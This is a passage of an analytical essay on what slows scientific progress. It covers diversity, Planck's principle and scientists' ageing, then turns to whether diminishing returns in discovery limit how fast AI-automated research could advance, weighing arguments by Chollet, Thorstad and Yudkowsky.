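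### Mavericks and followers

Scientists also influence each other's choice of topics. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon, 2009) simulated scientists who walk across a landscape with two hills. Each place is a way of studying a subject, and its height is the importance of what a scientist can learn there. Followers prefer places that others have already visited, while mavericks avoid them. Mavericks explored the important ground far better than followers did, and adding some mavericks to a community of followers helped the followers too.

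Jason McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson replied in 2015 that Weisberg and Muldoon's conclusions resulted from errors, and that seeking out new approaches isn't always the best strategy. In 2017 Samuli Pöyhönen found that a mix of strategies helped only when the problems were hard enough. The model also leaves out the risk to a real maverick's career. A simulated maverick that finds nothing simply takes another step, but a scientist who spends three years on a bad idea may not get another grant.

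### What happens in real research?

Some of the best causal evidence comes from the émigré chemists who increased American patenting in their fields by 31 percent. The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway, so Moser, Voena and Waldinger also estimated the effect using the fields of all the chemists the Nazis dismissed, wherever they ended up. The dismissals had nothing to do with which fields were about to grow in America, and the estimated effect was, if anything, larger.

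This is strong evidence that newcomers can speed up invention in the country that accepts them. But they both brought different knowledge and added to the number of good chemists, so the evidence can't show how much of the gain came from each.

For *The Diversity–Innovation Paradox in Science* (2020), Bas Hofstra and colleagues used software to search data on about 1.2 million American doctorates from 1977 to 2015 for theses that were the first to link two scientific concepts. Students whose sex or ethnic group was underrepresented in their field introduced more new links, but each of these links was used less often in later theses. Even when their links were as influential as other students' links, these students were less likely to get academic research jobs.

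The career gap suggests that a field can admit more kinds of people and still ignore much of what they add. The finding on novelty is only a correlation. Students from different groups may choose different subjects, and some subjects offer more unconnected concepts to link. A new link between concepts also isn't necessarily a good idea. If students have more new ideas because they are outsiders, the advantage may fade as their group becomes common in the field.

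*Gender-Diverse Teams Produce More Novel and Higher-Impact Scientific Ideas* (Yang et al., 2022) examined 6.6 million medical papers published since 2000. Teams of men and women were up to about 15 percent more likely than single-sex teams of the same size to write a very highly cited paper. Their papers were also more novel, though by a smaller margin, as measured by unusual combinations of cited journals. The pattern remained in comparisons of papers by the same researcher.

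That comparison rules out the simplest objection, that better scientists join mixed teams. But the same scientist may form a mixed team when a project is more promising or when a larger network offers a better choice of colleagues, so Yang and colleagues describe gender balance as a correlate of good work rather than a cause. The difference is also modest. If 5 papers in 100 normally become highly cited, a 15 percent increase would raise that to just under 6.

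### A faster rate or fewer dead ends?

In the growth law, a larger talent pool speeds up progress only while the share of people who can take part is rising. After that, technology stays at a higher level but grows at its old rate, as it does after any one-off increase in researchers. If β is three times λ, a lasting fourfold increase in researchers would eventually leave technology 59 percent above its old path.

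If a better mix of knowledge or approaches made every researcher more productive, it would raise θ, and its effect on growth would also fade. Diversity would raise the long-run growth rate only if variety kept increasing as a field grew, so that each new researcher duplicated less of others' work. That would raise λ. If λ rose from 0.5 to 0.6, long-run growth would be a fifth higher. None of the empirical studies tests this. American research also became much more open during the twentieth century while its measured productivity fell, so any such effect was too small to offset whatever was pushing productivity down.

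There is a better case that variety reduces the risk of getting stuck, though it rests mainly on models and a few historical examples. In Romaniega's example, the solvers can't get past B by adding more copies of the best one. They need someone who works differently. If quantum gravity is stuck in the same way, more string theorists won't help much, but a few physicists with a different idea might.

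## Does science have to wait for older scientists to leave?

Even if a few physicists found a better approach to quantum gravity, they would still have to win over the rest. Max Planck wrote late in life that "a new scientific truth does not triumph by convincing its opponents", but because they eventually die and a new generation grows up with the new idea. The economist Paul Samuelson later shortened this to the line that science progresses one funeral at a time. Antoine Lavoisier had said something similar in the eighteenth century, when his theory of burning was replacing one based on a supposed substance called phlogiston. In a passage quoted in Nintil's *Age and science*, he puts his hopes in young people who come to chemistry without prejudice.

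Planck's principle, as historians now call it, makes two claims. The first is that older scientists resist new theories more than younger ones do. The second is that fields change mainly because scientists leave, not because they change their minds. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, if older scientists take five years to accept a new theory and younger ones take two, the first claim holds, but the field can change without the older scientists leaving.

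### If nobody changed their mind

Suppose nobody already working in a field ever accepts a new theory, while every newcomer does. If careers last 40 years and the field has equal numbers of people at every stage, one fortieth of the field retires each year. The theory's supporters make up a quarter of the field after 10 years, half after 20 and all of it after 40. Growth speeds this up, because more people join a growing field than leave it. In a field that has long grown by 4 percent a year, supporters reach half after about 13 years.

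If the field stays the same size but 10 percent of the remaining opponents change their minds each year, the theory wins over half the field in a little over five years. By then, retirement has replaced only 13 percent of the original members.

So the speed of acceptance is a rough test of Planck's claim about fields. If no one changes their mind, a new theory can gain support only from newcomers, who after ten years make up a quarter of a stable field, or about two fifths of one that grows by 4 percent a year. If nearly everyone accepts the theory in that time, many of its opponents must have changed their minds.

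### Darwin, continents and quanta

David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested the principle in 1978 on British scientists' response to Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859). Those who accepted evolution were 39.6 years old on average, and those who rejected it were 48.1. But age explained less than 10 percent of the variation in acceptance. Only a small minority still rejected evolution after ten years, so most of the older scientists must have come to accept it too.

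According to Scientific American, many scientists who accepted evolution still rejected Darwin's theory of natural selection, often because they thought a supernatural agency guided the process. Natural selection won general acceptance only in the 1930s and 1940s, long after the scientists of 1859 had died. The timing fits Planck's claim, but many biologists of the next generation had also doubted natural selection. General acceptance required genetics, which supplied the account of inheritance that Darwin lacked.

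Geology has an even clearer case. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart, and most geologists rejected the idea. NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* says that the crucial evidence lay on the sea floor. When researchers found it in the 1960s, they quickly accepted drift and plate tectonics, the theory that explains why continents move. Works in Progress' *On the origin of continents* says the idea went from fringe to total acceptance in ten years, "with nary a funeral in sight". Peter Messeri found in 1988 that older geologists had adopted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones. Senior scientists may have found it easier to take the risk because they already had secure jobs.

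By the start of the 1960s, almost everyone who had been a geologist in 1912 had retired or died, but most of their successors still rejected drift, so a change of generation hadn't been enough to get it accepted. Opposition also varied by nationality, which age can't easily explain. Americans were the most hostile, and NCSE points out that few of them had research interests in the Southern Hemisphere, where much of the early evidence was.

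In physics, most German theorists accepted special relativity within about six years of its publication in 1905, and Planck, then aged 47, was one of its first champions. Physicists took longer to accept his own quanta. Henri Poincaré did so at 57, after hearing the arguments at a conference in 1911, and showed mathematically that Planck's radiation law required them. This helped to persuade James Jeans, a prominent British critic. Most leading theorists were using quantum mechanics within two or three years of its development in 1925 and 1926, including Arnold Sommerfeld, who was in his late fifties. Planck's complaint came out of an earlier quarrel about heat, in which the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald was one of his opponents. Ostwald also denied that atoms exist, but changed his mind in his mid-fifties because of new experiments.

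Lavoisier's chemical revolution is a less clear case. The sociologist H. Gilman McCann found that the earliest converts were middle-aged men close to Lavoisier. Younger chemists became more likely to convert only after 1785, when the theory was already winning. McCann also thought that British chemists of all ages were slower to convert because their community was growing older while the French one was getting younger. That would be an effect of age on a whole field, but two countries are too few to establish it.

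The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier concludes from such episodes that the vast majority of scientists change their minds when the arguments are good. That seems right about the greatest theories, but those have the strongest evidence. A physicist in 1930 could hardly have worked on atoms without using quantum mechanics, but a biologist who ignores a promising new method may do well for decades.

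### When a leading scientist dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested the principle on this more ordinary kind of research. The study started with 12,935 eminent US life scientists, chosen for their grants, citations, patents or honours. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 61.

Azoulay and colleagues defined a small field around each paper that a star had published as senior author in the last five years of life. Each field consisted of the articles most similar to that paper in keywords, title and abstract. There were 3,076 fields, with about 76 articles each by the year of the star's death. The researchers excluded the star's own papers when they measured a field's later output, so any decline wasn't simply the loss of the star's work.

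The comparison group consisted of 31,142 fields built in the same way around papers by 5,809 stars who were still alive. Each of these papers came from the same journal and year as a dead star's paper and had a similar number of authors and citations. The two stars' ages were within five years of each other. Both groups of fields followed similar paths before the deaths, so the comparison fields give a good idea of what would have happened if the stars had lived.

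After a star scientist died, former coauthors published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the field than expected, and everyone else published 8.6 percent more. Coauthors had written only about 11 percent of the earlier articles, so for every 100 papers the field would otherwise have produced, they wrote about two fewer and others wrote nearly eight more. Azoulay and colleagues estimate that the field's total output rose by about 5 percent, which could be due to chance.

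The extra papers were unusually influential. The number of papers by non-collaborators that reached the top 1 percent by citations rose by 38 percent, while the number in the bottom quarter didn't rise. Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the field before. They worked on its central questions, but drew on more recent research and were less likely to cite the star.

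This supports Planck's claim about fields better than the history of great theories does. But the newcomers were mostly researchers who moved in from other fields, not a new generation. People publishing their first paper wrote only about 1 percent of the articles in the sample. The deaths of younger stars accounted for most of the effect, while those of older stars made a small and uncertain difference. If people became more obstructive with age, the oldest stars' deaths should have opened up their fields the most, though some of the oldest may already have lost much of their influence.

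### What kept the outsiders away?

Few of the stars were in a position to block rivals through control of grants or journals. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 had sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research in the United States, and only three had edited journals.

Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders stayed away because they didn't expect challenging such a prominent figure to be worthwhile. After the more highly cited half of the stars died, outsiders' output in their fields rose by about 13 percent. In the other half's fields it rose by only 4 percent, which could be due to chance.

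A star's coauthors may also have kept some outsiders out of the field after the star's death. Among the more highly cited stars, outsiders' output rose by 14 percent where few or none of the star's coauthors had served on grant panels, but didn't rise where more had. Fields in which coauthors mostly worked with each other also seemed harder to enter. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result, because such fields may differ in other ways and several of the differences could be due to chance.

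The deaths mainly changed which problems people worked on and whose ideas they used, and this evidence doesn't show that they increased the total amount of discovery. The newcomers' overall output didn't rise, so their extra papers in the star's field replaced papers they would have written elsewhere. By the disruption index, the new work didn't overturn the field's earlier ideas. The shift could still speed up progress if the new problems were more fruitful than the ones the newcomers left, but nobody has measured the value of the work they gave up.

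### Growing attached to old ideas

*Aging and the narrowing of scientific innovation* (2025), by Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans, examines how scientists' work changes as they age. It covers 12.5 million scientists who published between 1960 and 2020, and was a preprint before it appeared in *Science* in May 2026. As Steimer (2026) reports in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, older scientists' papers more often connected previously unconnected work but were less disruptive. The average age of the references in a scientist's papers also rose by about one month per year of career. Pittwire (2026) adds that the paper a scientist cited most had typically appeared two years before that scientist's own first publication.

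The age of the papers these scientists cite rises by only one month a year, which means that most of their reading keeps up with the field. If they stopped reading new work altogether, it would rise by a full year every year.

Cui's team also found, by comparing preprints with their published versions, that older reviewers tend to push authors towards older references. An earlier version of the research, *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (Cui, Wu and Evans, 2022), reported that scientists criticize other work more often as they age, and that critics tend to be older than the authors they criticize. Topics also changed more slowly in fields with a larger share of older scientists. The ageing usually came before the slowdown, which makes it less likely that young people were just avoiding stagnant fields. But Cui and colleagues said they couldn't identify the cause. A cut in funding, for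 example, might first stop a field from hiring young people and then reduce the number of new topics.

In 1994, American universities lost the right to make professors retire at 70, which created a natural test. The *Science* paper compared American scientists' references with those of British scientists and concluded that the change caused Americans to cite older work. Larrègue and Gingras dispute this. The difference was only about 0.3 years and was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999. When they extended the comparison, they found that references had been getting older in both countries well before 1994, with no visible break afterwards. In Web of Science data for 1995 to 2024, the average reference was 9.9 years old in British papers and 10 in American ones. They also note that France, Germany and Switzerland still make professors retire but don't score higher than the United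 States on the disruption index.

The criticism of the retirement result is convincing. The result doesn't show that age has no effect on individuals, because professors over 70 are a small part of the workforce and a change in their numbers might barely affect a national average.

The finding that disruption falls with age also depends on the disruption index, and senior scientists' scores could be closer to zero just because they write longer reference lists. Studies of the words scientists use avoid this problem. In *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, Packalen and Bhattacharya searched the text of nearly all biomedical articles published since 1946 for new ideas and found that younger researchers were more likely to build on them. This is good evidence that younger scientists try new ideas more readily, though an idea that many people try may still be wrong or unimportant.

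### Scientists who keep moving

Age may matter less than how long someone has stayed in the same place intellectually. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, examined 49 million publications by 3 million scientists and measured how quickly each scientist entered new fields. If N is the number of papers a scientist has written and F is the number of fields they cover, F grows roughly in proportion to

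N^b

where b is higher for people who keep moving. Herbert Simon, who worked on psychology, economics and computer science, has a b of 0.72. The particle physicist Giovanni Abbiendi has a b of 0.23. As the number of papers grows from 1 to 100, this formula multiplies the number of fields by about 28 for Simon and by about 3 for Abbiendi.

Lin and colleagues followed 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years. The chance that a paper was among the 5 percent most disruptive fell with career age in every group, including those who moved the most. But the quarter who moved the most had a higher chance than the others throughout their careers. Late in their careers, they were about as likely to write a highly disruptive paper as the quarter who moved the least were at the start of theirs. They were also less attached to the literature from early in their careers, and their most-cited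 reference was more often a recent paper.

If moving between fields causes this difference, science needn't wait for people to retire, because they could do more original work by changing subject. The study doesn't establish that moving is the cause. More original people may get bored and change fields sooner. A newcomer to a field may also not know its standard works and so not cite them, which can raise a paper's disruption score without making it more original. The pivot penalty that Hill, Yin and colleagues found is another reason for doubt. Both findings could be true if changing subject produces more failures along with a few more original successes, but neither study shows this.

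Moving also puts individual scientists at a disadvantage when universities reward output, because those who moved most published fewer papers a year throughout their careers. Lin and colleagues found that such scientists became rarer during the twentieth century in all ten disciplines they examined, especially in the natural sciences. Students also tended to resemble their supervisors in how much they moved, so a field of specialists may keep producing specialists after its older members retire.

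### When resistance is reasonable

Older scientists who reject a new theory often have good reasons. Lord Kelvin and other physicists calculated that the Earth was at most about 100 million years old, which gave biologists a serious argument against natural selection because it seemed to need much longer. Kelvin was wrong, but only because the Earth works in ways that nobody yet understood. According to Science News' *How the Earth-shaking theory of plate tectonics was born*, Wegener's critics found continental drift too speculative and at odds with established geological principles. Wegener also never found a force strong enough to move a continent.

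Most radical ideas are wrong, so a field that accepted each one after its first encouraging result would mostly accept wrong ideas. Suppose scientists propose 1,000 radical theories, of which 50 are right. A right theory passes any given test 80 percent of the time, and a wrong one passes 20 percent of the time by luck or error.

| Tests a theory must pass | Right theories accepted | Wrong theories accepted | Share of accepted theories that are right |
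|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 2 | 32 | 38 | 46% |
| 3 | 26 | 8 | 77% |

A field that insists on three successes rejects nearly all the wrong theories, but also almost half of the right ones. Whether that is too strict depends on what happens to the right theories it rejects. If somebody keeps working on one, as a few geologists did with continental drift, strictness only delays its acceptance, but if nobody dares to, the field may lose it for a generation.

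Opponents can also help a theory by attacking it well. Nautilus' *Is This Why Science Advances One Funeral at a Time?* (2026) quotes Cui's team as saying that Einstein went "from disruptor to gatekeeper" when he turned against quantum mechanics. He was wrong to expect that the theory would be replaced, but one of his attacks, published with two younger colleagues in 1935, was among the most fruitful things written about it in that decade. It drew attention to what physicists now call entanglement, in which measurements on distant particles give linked results. Physicists later tested this in experiments that won the 2022 Nobel Prize.

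Experience also helps scientists who try new ideas. In Packalen and Bhattacharya's data, the papers most likely to use new ideas had a young first author, who usually does most of the work, and a more experienced last author, who usually runs the laboratory. A young scientist may be quicker to see that a new method is interesting, while an older one may know which problem it could solve. Azoulay and colleagues add that gatekeepers may help a young field settle on shared methods and build on its own results. The prospect of leading a field might also encourage people to take the risk of starting one.

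### How much can turnover explain?

Scientists have been getting older, so Planck's principle could in theory account for some of the fall in research productivity. Fons-Rosen, Gaulé and Hrendash (2023), in *Why Has Science Become an Old Man's Game?*, followed chemists at American universities over fifty years and found that their average age rose mainly because universities hired more slowly and professors retired later. Slower hiring also makes the field older in the simple model, where newcomers make up half the field after 13 years if it grows by 4 percent a year and after 20 years if it doesn't grow.

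But ageing is far too small a change to explain much of the decline. Even if scientists in the second half of their careers never made a breakthrough, and their share of a field rose from a third to a half, breakthroughs per scientist would fall by only a quarter, whereas American research productivity fell 41-fold. This calculation leaves out breakthroughs that older scientists prevent others from making, but the deaths of 452 star scientists didn't raise the newcomers' total output.

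Slow acceptance can do more damage when each discovery depends on the one before. If every new theory takes 20 years to be accepted but other work continues in the meantime, discoveries come into use later but are just as frequent. Suppose instead that a fundamental theory takes 30 years to develop, and nobody can begin the next until most of the field accepts it. If acceptance takes 5 years, the field gets a new theory every 35 years. If the field has to wait 20 years for opponents to retire, it gets one every 50 years, a rate 30 percent lower. Relativity and quantum mechanics took closer to 5 years to be accepted than 20.

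Slow turnover is an even less likely explanation for the present state of fundamental physics. Physicists finished the Standard Model about fifty years ago, which is longer than a 40-year career. Most of the physicists working then have since retired or died, yet no other theory has replaced the model. Senior physicists help choose who gets hired, so new people may not bring new ideas, but in that case more retirements won't help either.

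## Does the record of human science limit how fast machines can advance?

An AI system has no career to protect and never retires, but it could still face problems as hard as the ones that hold up physicists. Many sceptics about an intelligence explosion expect exactly that. Their argument has four steps:

1. Science has received exponentially more effort but has advanced at a steady pace.
2. The reason is that discovery itself gets harder, not that humans are bad at it.
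3. Discovery will also get harder for machines that do AI research.
4. So AI progress won't explode, even if AI does all the research.

Some of the best-known people in the field reject the conclusion. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned in September 2026 that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion. Naam (2026) set out a sceptic's view at almost the same time in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*.

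### Chollet's pool of discoveries

The simplest version of the argument is a model published in 2012 by Chollet, the AI researcher who created the software library Keras. In the model, a new field has 100 possible discoveries, each with an impact and a required effort that are random numbers from 0 to 100. Researchers arrive one after another, each with 100 points of effort for a whole career, and each chooses the remaining discoveries that give the greatest total impact within that limit. Over 100 runs, the first researcher achieved an average of 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246, because the first takes the important discoveries that need little effort.

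Chollet concludes that making an impact in a field gets exponentially harder, and that more scientists with better tools only make up for this. He then replaces the researchers with a single AI that studies AI and rewrites its own code:

1. The AI's speed is proportional to everything it has discovered so far, so each discovery makes the next one quicker.
2. Each discovery adds less than the one before, by a constant factor.
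3. Gains that shrink by a constant factor add up to a finite total, so the AI's knowledge has a ceiling, and so does its speed.
4. The gains keep shrinking after the speed has levelled off, so the rate of progress falls towards zero.

Suppose the first discovery is worth 100 points and each later one is worth half as much as the last. The total can never exceed 200, so the AI never works more than twice as fast as it did after its first discovery. The tenth discovery adds 0.2 points. By then the AI is advancing less than 1 percent as fast as when it made its second discovery. Chollet compares the AI to "a frustrated grad student" and says it would need exponentially more computing power to keep up linear progress.

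### Where the slowdown comes from

Most of this result comes from the constant factor in step 2, which Chollet's own simulation doesn't support. If impact fell exponentially, each researcher would achieve the same fraction of what the previous one did. But in the simulation, the second researcher achieved 61 percent less than the first, and the third only 21 percent less than the second.

We can work out the pattern by replacing the random draws with averages. Once researchers have taken every discovery that offers more than r points of impact per point of effort, they have spent about 10,000/(6r²) points of effort and achieved about 10,000/(3r) points of impact. Since n researchers spend 100n points, their total impact is about

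816 × √n

This gives 816, 338 and 259 for the first three researchers, close to Chollet's figures. It holds for about the first 17, after which the gains fall linearly to zero.

The AI's gains then shrink in proportion to 1/√n while its speed grows in proportion to √n, so the two cancel out. With Chollet's numbers, the AI would make the second gain of 310 at a speed of 801, and the third gain of 246 at a speed of 1,111. Multiplying each gain by its speed gives about 248,000 and 273,000, so progress doesn't slow. The AI would advance at a roughly constant rate, without extra computing power, until it had achieved about two thirds of the pool's total impact. If its speed grew with the square of its knowledge, it would accelerate until that point.

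The AI eventually stops because the pool is finite. Chollet acknowledges that the result would not hold for an infinite pool and that a large one could allow exponential progress at first. He also says it doesn't matter whether the pool holds a hundred discoveries or a million, since this only changes the scale, but the scale matters a great deal for a forecast. The early phase lasts until about the 17th researcher with a hundred discoveries and until about the 167,000th with a million.

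New fields could also refill the pool of possible discoveries. Chollet replies that the ideas that open new fields come from their own finite pool, which also runs down. He may be right, but this is an assumption about how much there is to discover, and the model can't be used to test it.

Chollet returned to the subject in 2017 with a less mathematical essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argues that intelligence depends on a body, a culture and tools as much as on a brain, and that very intelligent people don't take over the world. He adds that civilisation already improves itself, but whenever one part gets better, another becomes the bottleneck. In the interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he imagines an engine that produces more thrust the faster it accelerates. Air resistance still keeps it from reaching infinite speed, and without air some other limit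 would. He calls this an intuition, not a proof.

Chollet weakens his case when he suggests in the interview that science works like a market, in which people adjust their spending to keep progress linear because they expect linear progress. If so, part of the steady pace reflects how much people chose to spend, and AI companies may choose differently.

### Thorstad's more careful case

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues that supporters of an intelligence explosion haven't given enough evidence for such an extreme claim, though he doesn't try to prove that one is impossible. Supporters usually imagine machines hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. Intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, while in a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the same growth takes less than eighteen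 months.

One of Thorstad's reasons for doubt is depletion. The number of new American drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He concedes that AI should master a large stock of knowledge more easily than people do. But he attributes depletion to the problems themselves, which he thinks are just as hard whoever works on them.

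Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks doesn't depend on depletion. If nine tenths of a process can go faster but the rest can't, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. New factories, mines and power stations take time to build, and he doubts that anyone could make all of these thousands of times more efficient at once.

He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. In a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, exponentially more computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling. The chess result, however, depends on measuring skill in Elo ratings. According to Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, a player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent has an expected score of 64 percent. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that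 these ratings are logarithms of playing strength, defined by the odds of winning. Each 100 points multiplies those odds by about 1.8, so a linear rise in ratings means exponential growth in strength.

Thorstad is more convincing when he examines his opponents' evidence. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing, who was only somewhat more capable than an average person but helped create the computer. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the start of a field, when easy discoveries were plentiful, and that it can't show that the proportion holds through many rounds of improvement.

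The claim he argues against is so extreme that he could be right and AI could still advance very quickly. If progress became ten times faster before a bottleneck stopped it from accelerating further, that would fall far short of an explosion, but a century of progress would fit into a decade.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet's 2017 essay point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He broadly accepts that science has advanced linearly in recent history. But he blames this on "human bureaucracies shooting themselves in the foot" and doesn't expect a single unified agent to do the same.

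That is the weaker part of his reply, because bad institutions can't easily explain such a long decline in research productivity. Bureaucracy doesn't slow a chess program, yet each additional 100 rating points still takes far more computing power than the last 100.

Yudkowsky argues more convincingly that human limits don't apply to other minds. Einstein's brain wasn't a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster, so we can't infer from his career what such a brain would achieve. By Chollet's reasoning, the modest achievements of the cleverest chimpanzees would prove that no human could reach the Moon. People also spent centuries learning to play Go well, but AlphaGo Zero surpassed them all after playing against itself for three days, without learning from any human games.

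Go is an unusually favourable case, because a computer can easily play millions of games and always knows who won. *State of play of AI progress*, an essay from 2025, makes this objection and describes AI research as messy work with data, hunches and lucky finds. It is still unclear whether AI will advance in such work as it did in Go, but it has since made great advances in mathematics, where computers can also check the answers. Those results helped change the mind of the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. In November 2026, he said in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected automated research to compress a great deal of AI progress into a single year.

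Yudkowsky also asks what would happen if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but had only ordinary computers. He guesses that progress might become 50 times faster. In the growth law, that corresponds to a duplication parameter λ of about 0.57, well below 1. His optimism is therefore consistent with diminishing returns to research.

### How the pace depends on effort

Discoveries may become harder to make for machines as well as people, but that would not necessarily cap how fast machines can advance. The record of human science shows how much effort progress has required, and AI could change how quickly that effort grows.

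In the growth law with λ = 1 and β = 3, progress settles at a third of the growth rate of research input. If AI allowed research input to double every year, its growth rate would be about 69 percent, compounded continuously. Progress would then settle at about 23 percent a year, even though the problems would be no easier than before.

Human research effort can't grow like that for long, because people take decades to raise and educate. An AI company can start more copies of a model as soon as it has the chips to run them. Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agrees with parts of Chollet's essay but thinks that simulating even average humans would speed up discovery if there were more of them and they ran faster. His claim that science has already been accelerating is harder to reconcile with the last century's record.

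Even a single large increase in effort would matter. If β is three times λ, a lasting thousandfold increase in researchers would eventually raise technology to ten times the level it would otherwise have reached. At 1.25 percent a year, that gain would normally take about 185 years. After the gain, progress would return to its old rate, so this wouldn't be an explosion in the usual sense.

So even if the first three steps of the sceptics' argument are true, the conclusion follows only if research input won't grow much faster than in the past. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that AI could supply that faster growth itself by improving its own efficiency. Whether it can depends on how quickly AI research gets harder.

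### What copying makes easier

Some of the things that slow human science have nothing to do with how hard the problems are. The clearest example is training, because every human physicist has to learn physics from the beginning. A company can train a model once and run thousands of copies with the same knowledge. This removes much of the burden of knowledge, but not all of it, because a copy doesn't automatically gain what another copy learns on the job. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says that today's models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities.

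Communication should also be easier among machines than among people. Yudkowsky mentions a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online. He takes this as a sign that human brains don't combine well, partly because speech is slow.

In the ladder model of Nunn and colleagues, a community of 10,000 climbs about 80 rungs per unit of time. If every discovery reached everyone at once, nobody would have to catch up, and the community would climb 10,000 rungs instead. This is an upper limit, because the model treats innovations as instantaneous and so ignores copies working on the same rung at the same time. Real agents also have to use computing power to read each other's results.

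An AI doesn't need tenure, grants or a long publication list, so career worries won't make it avoid risky projects. But its developers have their own incentives. *State of play of AI progress* describes how AI companies treat well-known tests as targets and pay for training data that closely resembles the test questions. A company that rewards its AI researchers for test scores could get the same narrow, safe work that universities get when they count papers.

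### Many copies of the same opinion

AI could either weaken or strengthen science's attachment to old ideas. A model has no reputation that depends on a theory, and its developers can retrain it when the evidence changes, but it learns from what people have already written. At a physics meeting in March 2026, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz predicted that AI could give the world "10,000 Einsteins a century". Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, replied that language models give the consensus answer, while the best physicists give a different one. *Is 'vibe physics' the future?* (Chua 2026) also reports that both men thought AI might learn to ask good questions within ten years. The new mathematical results are evidence against the idea that AI can only repeat the consensus, although solving a known problem is different from choosing a new one.

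Lack of variety is a more serious concern, because copying makes it worse. Ten thousand copies of one model have the same blind spots, unlike ten thousand physicists with different teachers and interests, so the copies may all get stuck where the best solver in Romaniega's example did. Using models from different companies may not help much. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* cites a study of leading models from four providers, in which the correlation between any two models' errors in chemistry and physics was above 0.8. The study attributes this to shared training data.

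A correlation that high makes it much harder for one model to check another. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong. If their errors were independent, the second would miss about 4 of the 20 questions the first got wrong. With a correlation of 0.8, it would miss about 17.

Developers can make copies more varied by giving them different instructions, data or goals, and they can pay for some copies to pursue unpopular ideas. Funders find it harder to get human scientists to do this, because scientists have careers to protect. So even if machines are less varied than people by default, they could be easier to diversify.

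### Experiments, chips and time

Running more copies of an AI researcher doesn't provide more particle accelerators. A biologist still has to wait for cells to grow, however many AI assistants plan the experiment, and adding machines doesn't make high-energy neutrinos reach a detector any sooner.

AI research needs fewer physical experiments, but it needs a great deal of computing power, which companies also need to serve their customers. *State of play of AI progress* mentions that Meta used only 16,000 of its 400,000 graphics processors to train its Llama 3 model. The essay was a response to AI 2027, a forecast in which AI eventually makes AI research more than a hundred times faster. A reader who thinks rapid acceleration is likely replied in a comment that the forecast already allows for scarce computing power, because it expects the equivalent of about eight million human researchers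 to speed up progress only 25-fold. This answers the criticism that the forecast ignored limits on computing power, though the 25-fold figure is still an estimate.

Time also limits progress, because each new AI takes a while to design and train. Forethought calls this the generation time and shows that progress can't become infinitely fast in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who double computing speed in two years, then in one year because they now think twice as fast, then in six months. They would make infinitely many improvements within four years if this pattern continued. If each doubling had to take at least three months, speed would never become infinite, but it would still eventually grow 16-fold a year.

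### More papers, fewer topics

Scientists have used AI for long enough to show how it affects human research. The best-known evidence is the full study from Evans's group, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, which Hao, Xu and colleagues published in *Nature* in January 2026. They used a language model to search 41 million papers in six natural sciences for those whose titles or abstracts indicated the use of AI. They found 310,957 between 1980 and 2025, or 0.75 percent of the total.

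Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. As a group, however, their papers covered a 4.63 percent narrower range of topics. To measure this, Hao and colleagues used a language model to turn each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, with papers on similar topics close together. They then measured how far the most distant paper in each sample lay from the centre. Later papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 percent less likely to cite each other.

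AI papers clustered where data were plentiful, which plausibly explains their narrower range. But the study compares AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't show that science as a whole became 4.63 percent narrower. AI users had three times the output, so they may cover more topics in total. Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but accept that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Most of the AI in the study was also older technology for finding patterns in data, not language models that can propose a research project.

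Other evidence suggests that AI can widen research. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, gave biologists structures for many proteins they had barely studied. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure then rose by 15 to 40 percent, relative to proteins that already had one. They found no effect so far on early drug development. *Does artificial intelligence advance science?* (2026) also links AI use to more novel papers, though the benefit depends on how researchers use it. AI seems to widen research when it supplies missing data, but it seems to have the opposite effect when it rewards researchers for choosing topics that already have plenty.

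### Could AI slow science down?

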